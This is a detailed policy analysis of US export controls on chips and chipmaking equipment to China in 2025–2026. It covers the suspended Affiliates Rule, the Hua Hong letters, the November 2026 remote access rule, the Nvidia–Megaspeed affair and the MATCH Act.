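| 9 October 2025 | | Announces wider rare-earth controls |
| 30 October 2025 | Bessent announces the suspension | Agrees to suspend the October controls |
| 10 November 2025 | Suspends the rule until 9 November 2026 | |
| 23 September 2026 | Announces a two-month extension of the truce | |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends the rare-earth pause to 10 January 2027 |
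| 24 November 2026 | | Extends the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027 |

In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to that month's American chip controls. After Busan, it paused the ban until 27 November 2026. UA.News' *China extends suspension of export restrictions for the US until January 27* (2026) notes that the pause applies only to the second clause of the Chinese announcement. Under that clause, officials generally had to refuse licences to export these materials to the United States.

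China has also paused an equivalent of the Entity List. In April 2025 it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American organisations. It later suspended the ban and has now extended that suspension by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Exporters still have to apply for a licence for each organisation.

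### A security rule traded away, or minerals secured

Both governments treated the suspension as part of a trade. People dispute whether the United States should have bargained with a security rule at all, and whether it got enough in return.

Much of the case against the suspension comes from BIS's own documents. In September 2025, after consulting four other departments, the bureau determined that the old "legally distinct" standard did not adequately protect national security. Six weeks later it restored that standard without finding that the danger had diminished. ArentFox Schiff (2025) pointed out that the news came from the Treasury secretary, not BIS. In its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS gave no reason for waiting another two months and said it had not considered the public comments. The suspension is also broader than a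 bargain with Beijing required because, as Baker McKenzie notes, it applies to the affiliates of listed companies from every country.

BIS could have made up for the suspension by listing important subsidiaries individually, as it had done before. It added 143 organisations to the list in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). For at least those six months, a Chinese company could set up a new subsidiary under the old standard with little sign that BIS would list it. The lack of new listings is more open to objection than the suspension, because the Busan terms that the White House published did not forbid BIS from adding to the list.

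Supporters of the trade can point to how much American industry depends on Chinese minerals. China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025 and mined 36 percent of its antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Chipmakers use some of these materials, so a long cut-off could have hurt the industry that the export controls are meant to keep ahead.

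China delivered at least part of what it promised. Trivium China's *Rare earth general licenses, soybean purchases show durability of US-China trade truce* reported that China's commerce ministry in effect confirmed in December 2025 that it was issuing general licences for rare earths. UNN's *US in no rush to extend trade truce with China* reported that Bessent was satisfied with mineral supplies in May 2026. By September, however, American officials were complaining that rare-earth deliveries were lagging.

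The White House described the general licences as the de facto removal of controls that China had imposed since 2023, but press reports contradicted this at the time, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. China has required licences to export seven rare earths since April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium, which are critical for high-performance magnets. Exporters still need a licence for each case.

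The value of the trade depends partly on why China acted in October. If it imposed the new rare-earth controls because of the Affiliates Rule, then suspending both only returned the two countries to where they had been in September. Relief from the older measures, such as the gallium ban, would be a real gain. But the United States also lowered tariffs in exchange for that relief, and the published terms do not show how much the rule's suspension contributed to it.

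Once the rule is permanently in force, American officials can no longer threaten to bring it back or offer to postpone it in negotiations, so they have a reason to keep extending the suspension. The National Law Review expects the rule to remain a negotiating tool and quotes a former BIS official as saying that major companies are already changing their contracts in case it returns. The suspended rule may therefore still discourage a few sales by cautious exporters. Congress could remove the issue from the trade talks by covering affiliates in law, as the MATCH Act would.

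Some evidence suggests that Beijing would tolerate more controls than this bargain implies. It extended the gallium pause on 24 November 2026 even though Washington had tightened its rules on AI chips days before that month's summit in Shenzhen. But China extended the pause by only two months and threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, so American officials could not count on the same restraint if the Affiliates Rule returned in January.

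### The estimate of 245 licence applications

The only official measure of what the suspension changed is an estimate of paperwork. BIS expected a one-year pause to mean 245 fewer licence applications, which is simply its September 2025 estimate for the rule with the sign reversed. That estimate had five parts:

| Part of the rule | Change in applications a year |
|---|---|
| Affiliates of companies on the Entity List | +170 |
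| Extension of the foreign direct product rules | +5 |
| Affiliates of companies on a separate list of military buyers | +30 |
| Affiliates of parties under certain Treasury sanctions | +55 |
| Temporary licence, first year only | −10 |

These add up to 250, not 245, perhaps because BIS left out the five applications under the product rules. BIS also kept the deduction for the temporary licence, although that licence would have expired about three weeks into the year of the suspension. When BIS extended the suspension by two months, it estimated no change in applications, whereas 245 a year would imply about 41 fewer. It was presumably comparing the extension with the suspension already in place rather than with the rule's return.

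The errors are small, and the estimate still shows that BIS expected less than one extra licence application per working day across all goods and countries. That weakens the complaint that the rule would have overwhelmed the licensing system. Companies' main burden would have been checking who owned their customers, including the many customers to whom sales turned out not to need a licence.

The figure is a poor measure of how many sales the suspension allowed. If BIS presumes denial for A and B, a toolmaker may turn down River Chips' order without applying for a license. Suspending the rule lets that sale go ahead but doesn't lower the number of applications, because the toolmaker wouldn't have filed one. The estimate could therefore be low even if the rule deters many sales.

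The estimate also does not measure the value of the goods, since an application for a replacement valve counts the same as one for a row of etching machines. In February 2026 Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment they had allegedly re-exported without licences. They had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing business after a customer was added to the Entity List. The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, so one customer's listing led to a case over about $126 million of equipment. BIS did not say how many of the 245 applications would have concerned chipmaking equipment, but even a few dozen could cover a significant number of machines.

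### Annual licences for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

BIS also tightened its rules for foreign-owned fabs in China in 2025, and that change did take effect. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips there, and both had "validated end-user" status, which let suppliers send them specified American equipment without applying for a licence each time. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the programme at the end of the year: Samsung's fab in Xi'an, SK Hynix's fab in Wuxi and the plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC lost a similar permission for its fab in Nanjing.

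BIS had announced about four months in advance that it would withdraw the South Korean companies' permissions. It said it would approve what they needed to run their existing fabs, but not equipment to expand them or move them to newer technology. It then replaced the open-ended permissions with licences covering 2026 for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

The Affiliates Rule would not have had this effect, because listed Chinese companies do not own these fabs. Because the fabs keep needing parts and replacement equipment, BIS can reconsider each year what the owners may bring in. The owners have to plan investments that last many years around one-year permissions. The White House did not include these fabs among the concessions it listed after Busan, and the old permissions ended on schedule seven weeks after BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule.

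## 2026: letters to toolmakers, and a new rule on chips but not on machines

ChinaTalk observed in June 2026 that the United States had not substantively updated its controls on chips or chipmaking equipment since December 2024. BIS issued a major rule on AI chips in November 2026, but the observation still holds for equipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcements collected in *News and Updates* include only one policy change specifically on equipment between March 2025 and early December 2026, the August 2025 withdrawal of the open-ended permissions for foreign-owned fabs in China. The collection is incomplete, since it has no entry for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and a technical correction could be missing too. But a rule restricting new kinds of machine is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because toolmakers' lawyers and investors follow BIS closely.

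If BIS had kept to its earlier pace of roughly one equipment rule a year, it would have issued two more by now. Nobody seems to have reported a draft of either, and no official is known to have promised one. The word "delay" therefore applies more loosely here than in 2024, when officials had a draft and missed their own target date.

### The listings that BIS held back

Officials did prepare additions to the Entity List. By May 2025, BIS had drafted a list that included subsidiaries of SMIC and of YMTC, a Chinese maker of NAND flash memory, according to *Chính quyền Mỹ lên kế hoạch đưa nhiều hãng sản xuất chip*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP that cited five people familiar with the matter. Officials also planned to list CXMT, the DRAM maker they had left out in December 2024. But the United States and China had just agreed in Geneva to lower tariffs for 90 days, and some officials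 feared that new export controls would damage the talks.

The listings had still not appeared in late July. *Tech curbs?* (Singh, 2025) summarised a *Financial Times* report that the administration had told BIS to hold back tougher controls on China, which frustrated some officials.

An interagency committee nevertheless approved CXMT, the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for listing during 2025. *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported in June 2026 that the administration had not acted on these approvals. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions. By 11 November 2026 BIS had gone more than a year without adding anyone to the list, the longest gap in over a decade, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled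 Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*.

These listings are the closest thing to a shelved equipment rule. CXMT's fabs run partly on American machines, and a listing would have required a licence for every item under US jurisdiction, including spare parts. The SMIC and YMTC subsidiaries would also have come under the Affiliates Rule if their parents owned at least half of them. BIS therefore tried to restrict those companies twice in 2025, first by listing them by name and then through a rule based on ownership, and both attempts were set aside for negotiations with Beijing.

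### The Hua Hong letters

BIS restricted some equipment sales in 2026 without publishing a rule. In late April the Commerce Department sent is-informed letters to at least a few companies, ordering them to halt certain shipments to two sites belonging to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. The recipients were believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026).

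Reuters had reported in March that Huali, Hua Hong's contract manufacturing business, was preparing a 7-nanometre process in Shanghai. Until then SMIC had been the only Chinese company able to make such chips. Huali began the work in 2025 with help from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker that BIS had listed in 2024, and planned to process a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei intended to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Huali. It isn't known whether American officials acted on the March report or on their own intelligence. Reuters' sources said only that officials believed the two sites might make China's most sophisticated chips.

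The end-use control already required a licence for anything sent to a fab that the seller knew was making such chips. But Huali's website described one of the sites, Fab 6, as a 28/22-nanometre fab, and did not mention the other, 8a, which was believed to be under construction. A supplier that relied on the website could have kept selling Fab 6 any machine outside the country-wide list. Once a supplier has a letter naming the site, the licence requirement no longer depends on what the supplier knew about the chips made there.

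BIS can also issue a letter much faster than a rule. It can skip public comment for both, but a rule that binds every exporter still needs definitions and exemptions that several departments can accept. The Hua Hong letters went out within about two months of the Reuters report on Huali, while the December 2024 rule was published more than four months after a draft was reported.

The drawback for BIS is that a letter binds only the company that receives it. A toolmaker without one can keep selling to a fab unless it knows that the fab makes advanced chips. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, said it was unclear whether other manufacturers had received letters or whether the ban covered more Hua Hong sites.

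McGuire called the letters overdue and welcome, but told Reuters that they would have no effect unless they covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong is not on the Entity List, so the December 2024 rules do not cover the less specialised machines that American companies build abroad and sell to it. An American company might therefore still be able to supply Fab 6 with some tools from a factory in Malaysia.

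Letters are also private. The public learned of these from two unnamed people, and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A similar letter to Nvidia became public by accident in 2026, when BIS published guidance on AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips* reports that an Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company because an earlier letter already required it to have a licence. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, did not immediately say whether it had received such a letter.

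BIS can turn a letter into a rule. In 2022 it wrote to Nvidia, AMD and the same three toolmakers, then included the restrictions from those letters in rules for everyone. Reuters reported that the Trump administration has used letters fairly often but has not always followed them with regulations. More than seven months after the Hua Hong letters, BIS has announced no rule based on them.

### Why ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling

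A letter to ASML or Tokyo Electron would have had little effect. The December 2024 rules exempt exporters in the Netherlands and Japan, and the two companies' machines usually stay below the limit on American parts.

The Dutch and Japanese governments could have stopped some sales under their own licensing rules, but neither was obliged to follow a private American letter. They also had a commercial reason to let servicing continue, because it accounts for up to 25 percent of an allied toolmaker's revenue, according to ChinaTalk.

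Reuters pointed out that Hua Hong might therefore replace some of the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. One of Reuters' sources expected American suppliers to lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant under construction or converting one to more advanced chips. On the day of the report, Lam's shares fell 3.1 percent, KLA's 4.7 percent and Applied Materials' 5.8 percent.

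A restriction is also most useful at those two kinds of plant. A fab under construction has yet to receive most of its machines, so a letter sent before 8a is complete can prevent more production than one sent a year later. How much it prevents depends on which tools Tokyo Electron or a Chinese company can supply instead. KLA's inspection machines would probably be the hardest to replace, given its lead in that market.

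### The remote access rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in data centres abroad. Anyone who sends such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the centre will give companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a rounder estimate of 750.

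Operators can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share workloads. The rule also covers chips already in place if the operator later rents them to Chinese customers above the limit (The National Law Review, 2026).

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless everyone involved has prior approval.

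This rule gives chips an end-use control much like the one for machines. An exporter now has to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, just as a toolmaker has to find out what a fab makes. But inspectors are better placed to check on chips than on machines. In 2025, according to Global News, Commerce agents and Singapore police checked the premises of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials don't have that kind of access to a fab in Shanghai.

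The rule affects fabs only through the chips they ship, and adds no restrictions on the machines they may buy. It makes it harder for a contract chipmaker to assume that an advanced chip made for an unfamiliar designer is not a restricted AI chip.

### Eighteen months from promise to rule

The rule took effect soon after BIS released it. Press reports described the effect as immediate, but the rule legally took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published the text, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from that date to obtain a licence.

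That took a year and a half. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and promises a replacement |
| July 2025 | Officials debate whether to replace it at all |
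| 26 February 2026 | A draft on worldwide chip exports is under review by other agencies |
| 13 March 2026 | The Commerce Department withdraws the draft |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS publishes guidance on chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries |
| August 2026 | The press reports work on a remote access rule |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the remote access rule |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
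| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for existing data centres to obtain a licence |

Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) linked the hesitation in July 2025 partly to trade talks. The February 2026 draft instead covered the terms on which foreign countries could import American chips in bulk. According to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, a former official thought the department had probably withdrawn the draft because the administration could not agree on an approach.

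In the meantime, the decision not to enforce the old rule had apparently left Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia able to buy advanced chips. Financial Express reported that this may have gone on for nearly a year before the May 2026 guidance, and cited one industry source's estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips.

The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* then gave Chinese customers about three months' warning of the November rule. Late publication is therefore a problem for chip rules as well as machine rules, so it doesn't explain why only the chip rule eventually came out.

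### Treasury, Commerce and the Nvidia affair

In its announcement of the November rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the department's rivals, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for action on chips for months, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a less restrictive approach. The Business Times carried an Axios report that Donald Trump had three times in 2026, most recently on 5 November, authorised a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and that Lutnick had repeatedly obstructed it.

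On 13 November, Bessent complained on television that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had all wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export-control list. Commerce "has the pen", he said, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

Trump defended Lutnick, suggesting that he may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, which was the president's own priority for most of the year. The Commerce Department said it had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. When former officials complained to Politico in July 2026 about delayed decisions and a stalled BIS, the White House said their anonymous complaints only showed that the official in charge was decisive and valuable, according to TechNews' *美媒：美監管機構未盡責，數千高階晶片恐流向北京* (2026).

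A scandal at Nvidia made the long-running dispute urgent. On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. China denies the allegation, and Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it shipped restricted chips there. Megaspeed had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

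BIS released the rule four days after Huang's resignation. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy under Biden, called the affair an "accelerant" in a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint as *The Jensen Huang saga has reinvigorated Washington’s China hawks*. That fits the dates, since officials were working on the rule in August and Trump had authorised a crackdown a week before Huang resigned. The scandal probably brought the release forward, but it can't have been why officials started drafting.

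### Why no equipment rule followed

None of these accounts mentions a proposal for new controls on machines. The departments that overruled Lutnick on chips may have wanted an equipment rule too, but Bessent's public complaints were about Nvidia and Megaspeed. He also announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in 2025, so he has not consistently favoured stricter controls. An equipment rule plausibly faced the same resistance at Commerce and lacked an equally determined sponsor, but this is only an inference.

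The effect of the trade truce is better documented. The order to BIS in 2025 and Kessler's reluctance to list Chinese companies show that officials held back controls to protect relations with Beijing. *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*, another *Wall Street Journal* article, carried by Hindustan Times, described a wider pause in January 2026 that also affected an expected rule on Chinese trucks. But the same caution delayed the chip rule too, so it explains why both kinds of control were late better than it explains why only the chip rule appeared.

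The truce may still have discouraged a rule on machines more than one on chips, because an equipment rule stops deliveries to fabs inside China, while the remote access rule mainly affects data centres elsewhere. China's foreign ministry nevertheless called the remote access rule economic coercion and promised countermeasures. The truce did not rule out every restriction on equipment, since American officials sent the April letters only weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing, though they may have expected the letters to stay private for longer.

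Dependence on allies is the most plausible obstacle that applies to machines but not to chips. Tokyo Electron could take over many of the sales that Lam and Applied Materials would lose under a new rule, whereas no Dutch or Japanese company offers a substitute for Nvidia's chips. Talks with allies helped delay the 2024 rule, but there are no similar reports of a draft waiting for their consent in 2025 or 2026, so this explanation is inferred from earlier behaviour.

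Toolmakers' sales are a weaker explanation. The companies had a motive to oppose a new rule, and their lobbying in 2024 is on record, but Nvidia had at least as much to lose and lobbied successfully. In April 2025 the White House shelved restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). The restrictions had been ready to take effect that week. The administration later imposed them, then reversed itself again. Lost revenue alone can't explain why the 2026 rule covered chips but not machines. The scandal may explain the difference if it weakened Nvidia's influence but not the toolmakers'.

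BIS had also lost many of the people who would write such a rule. One person familiar with the agency told KIOS that a staff shortage was delaying export controls in early 2025, after several senior officials had left, including the country's most experienced specialist. Staff shortages probably slow an equipment rule more than most, because someone has to define each type of machine by its physical performance. However, BIS published other rules in 2026, including one on gun silencers, so it had some capacity for work its leaders wanted done.

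Chip controls also had a more obvious gap than equipment controls. The administration needed to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had abandoned, and existing law did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The December 2024 equipment rules, by contrast, were still in force, and the Applied Materials settlement, the second-largest penalty in BIS's history, showed that officials could punish illegal shipments of machines without writing a new rule.

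More evidence may emerge soon, as Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and two senior Democrats have told him to preserve records on Nvidia's exports and on semiconductor trade measures. For now, the administration still appears, in public, to favour action on chips. In late November, Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China, according to a Chinese state-media report, Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

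On machines, the administration has instead supported efforts to pass legislation, Mint reported. It does not need a new law to restrict more equipment, because BIS already has the legal power to do so. But a bill would let officials tell Beijing that Congress had left them no choice, and they would not have to settle their own disagreement first.

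## The MATCH Act: Congress tries to set the deadline itself

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is meant to close the gap between American controls on chipmaking machines and the Dutch and Japanese ones. It would give allied governments a fixed number of days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines.

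Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and four senators from both parties introduced a Senate version on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill on 22 April, after Baumgartner had softened it. In June he offered a slightly different text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Congress had not published the final version by 5 December, so this section relies on these four texts and press reports.

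### Machines, fabs and parts

Every version bans certain machines from the whole of China and bans almost everything from certain fabs.

The country-wide ban would apply to equipment that China does not make in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would review the list every year, but Congress would put some machines on it from the start. The original House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), includes every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay error. BIS now restricts ASML's NXT:1980i only for particular buyers, and the Dutch government decides on exports case by case. Under the bill, even a Chinese fab that makes chips for cars could not buy one.

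The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has a stricter test of what China can make for itself. Production must meet 75 percent of demand from China and the other countries of concern, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere must be at least as willing to buy the Chinese machine as the market leader's. If a Chinese etching machine were as good as Lam's but its maker could supply only half the fabs that wanted one, Lam's machine would still be banned.

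The committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), has a shorter list. It no longer names tools that etch at very low temperatures, and it keeps only the lithography machines from entry 3B993. It still appears to cover all immersion machines, because it uses that entry's technical definition without what seems to be the overlay limit. The text also includes everything in entry 3B001, although Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that DUV lithography was now the only country-wide prohibition.

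The ban on supplying fabs covers Chinese plants that make advanced chips, as well as some others because of who owns them. The original House bill covers any plant that Huawei or Hua Hong owns, controls or has ever owned, or that manufactures at their direction. The same rule applies to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and to their joint ventures and research partners. Officials could therefore restrict a fab like Pengjin by showing that it worked for Huawei, without tracing who owns half its shares.

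The committee text no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, and it covers the other three companies only if a US end-user or end-use control already applied to them on 1 January 2026. Hua Hong's Fab 6 would be covered only if it made advanced chips, and officials would again have to determine that from outside the fab.

All versions of the bill treat Chinese toolmakers' plants as restricted facilities. The ban extends to foreign goods that contain any controlled American content or a chip presumed to be made with American technology, so it could stop a Japanese company from selling power supplies to Naura. The committee text also requires officials to consider a country-wide ban on particular parts, including electrostatic chucks, lasers and light sources for DUV machines. If they leave out any of these parts, they must explain why and certify that the government has no information suggesting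 it belongs on the list.

Existing fabs in China that belong to foreign companies, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are exempt. New ones would not be.

### Servicing: from a ban to a licence

American toolmakers may not service machines at China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. A clause in the MATCH Act would end this difference, and ChinaTalk considers it the part of the bill with the largest potential effect. The bill defines servicing broadly to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice.

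The April bills would have required licences for this servicing work and directed officials to deny them. The bills' country-wide controls cover servicing, so ASML would have had to stop maintaining immersion machines even at Chinese-owned fabs that make only older chips. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the restriction more narrowly, as applying at designated facilities.

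The committee replaced the ban with a licence requirement. However, its text requires officials to certify every year that they review applications to service restricted fabs under "the same standard" as export applications, which are presumed denied.

Judging by Bloomberg reporter Eastland's account, the latest version is similar. Toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines, but the bill would not ban the work outright. If negotiators kept the sentence about the same standard, ASML would probably lose most of its work at SMIC's advanced fabs. If they removed it, BIS could decide how much servicing to allow.

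The damage a complete withdrawal would do to the fabs depends heavily on spare parts. ChinaTalk found the bill vague on whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers, and expected the administration to enforce only the minimum. The committee text is clearer about lasers because it lists them among the parts officials must assess.

A licence is more flexible than a ban because BIS could allow repairs at a 28-nanometre fab and refuse adjustments that would raise output at SMIC. But BIS would have to know what each fab was making, a requirement that weakens the existing end-use control.

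### From signature to effect

The dates in the last column apply if Donald Trump signs the bill on 31 December 2026 and the final text keeps the committee's schedule.

| Step | April bills | Committee text | Date under committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with allies begin | Day 0 | Day 0 | 31 December 2026 |
| Officials list the machines and fabs | Day 60 | Day 90 | 31 March 2027 |
| Officials tell Congress how talks are going | Day 90 | Day 120 | 30 April 2027 |
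| Rules for American machines; decision on whether allies have matched | Day 150 | Day 240 | 28 August 2027 |
| Latest date for that decision with a waiver | Day 240 | Day 300 | 27 October 2027 |
| Rules for allied machines | No date | No date | Some time after the decision |

The Hindustan Times wrote in December that allies would have eight months, which suggests that negotiators chose 240 days, the most the Senate bill allows with its waiver.

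Officials could use the waiver only once, and only if an allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls. The committee text requires the secretaries of state, defence and energy to agree to a waiver. The June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), drops that requirement. It also lets officials keep confidential both the certification that allies have complied and the grounds for a waiver.

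The versions also differ on what happens at the deadline. The House texts require American controls to follow unless officials certify that every allied supplier country has matched them. The Senate bill requires them only if officials certify that a country has not matched them, that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would materially harm national security. Under the Senate bill, an official who wanted more time could decline to certify that diplomacy had failed, with no automatic consequence.

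BIS could extend its controls by removing the exemptions it gave Japan and the Netherlands in December 2024, claiming jurisdiction over the machines directly, or restricting the American components that go into them. Under the committee text, it would also have to send is-informed letters to the heads of the foreign toolmakers. If an ally later adopted matching controls, officials could lift the American ones, but they would have 60 days to reimpose them if the ally then weakened its own.

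### The agreement of 3 December

The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Herald Business' *US House passes NDAA restricting USFK cuts, cites need for shipbuilding cooperation*. It is unclear whether that bill included Baumgartner's amendment. The Senate's version was stalled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

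*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Nvidia affair then gave the export bills new momentum. On 12 November three House committee chairmen called on Congress to pass the MATCH Act as part of the defence package. Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last leader whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it along with two bills on AI chips. Scott agreed shortly before opening a hearing with Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive after 11 days.

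Both chambers still have to vote on the package, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but individual provisions can still be removed. In 2025 a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House removed a measure that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. If the MATCH Act were also removed, its sponsors could try again in January with a more supportive Senate leadership. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, is one of the bill's sponsors.

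### The supporters' case

Supporters point out that China can't yet replace these machines. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, says that without them China can't make its own chips and probably won't be able to for years. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The article also quotes FDD Action, an advocacy group that has endorsed the bill, as calling DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain.

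Lawmakers also want to control companies, not just individual fabs. A Chinese chipmaker can now buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one, and lawmakers say the bill would prevent this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). This describes the original bill well, but the committee text would do less to stop Huawei and Hua Hong.

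Another reason for the bill is fairness to American companies. Lam and Applied Materials gave up sales and servicing, assuming that allied governments would soon restrict their competitors too, but those governments have done so only in part. Supporters also argue that ASML would eventually lose the Chinese market anyway. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and ultimately push ASML out. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026) compares China's chip subsidies with those that made it dominant in solar panels.

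A law is harder to trade away than a regulation, so supporters had good reason to want one after BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for rare earths. ChinaTalk wrote that no later administration could undo these controls by itself, and that the House and Senate versions were identical in substance. But the House texts expire after five years, while the Senate bill has no expiry date.

### Objections from The Hague and Brussels

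The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June, when ministers were in Washington to discuss it for the second time in a short period (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

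The prime minister, Rob Jetten, added that the bill was unnecessary because suitable rules and agreements already existed, according to UA.News' *Premier Holandii nazwał amerykański projekt ustawy o chipach skrajnie nierozważnym*. American controls could also extend to Zeiss and Trumpf, two German suppliers of ASML. The objection has spread beyond the Netherlands. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European export controls had "no leakage", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

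Supporters can reply that the bill puts negotiation first and accepts any allied policy with the same practical effect. Allies could choose how to restrict their companies but would still have to restrict them, which is what the Dutch object to. Jetten's argument is stronger for the best immersion machines, which the Netherlands controlled before the United States did, than for the NXT:1980i, which it left uncontrolled for another year. Šefčovič doesn't answer the supporters' main complaint, which is about sales that European law allows.

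The Dutch government still wanted to stop the bill despite the softer terms on servicing, and would look for ways to resist its application if it passed, according to tradingcenter.it's 4 December article *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which cited Bloomberg.

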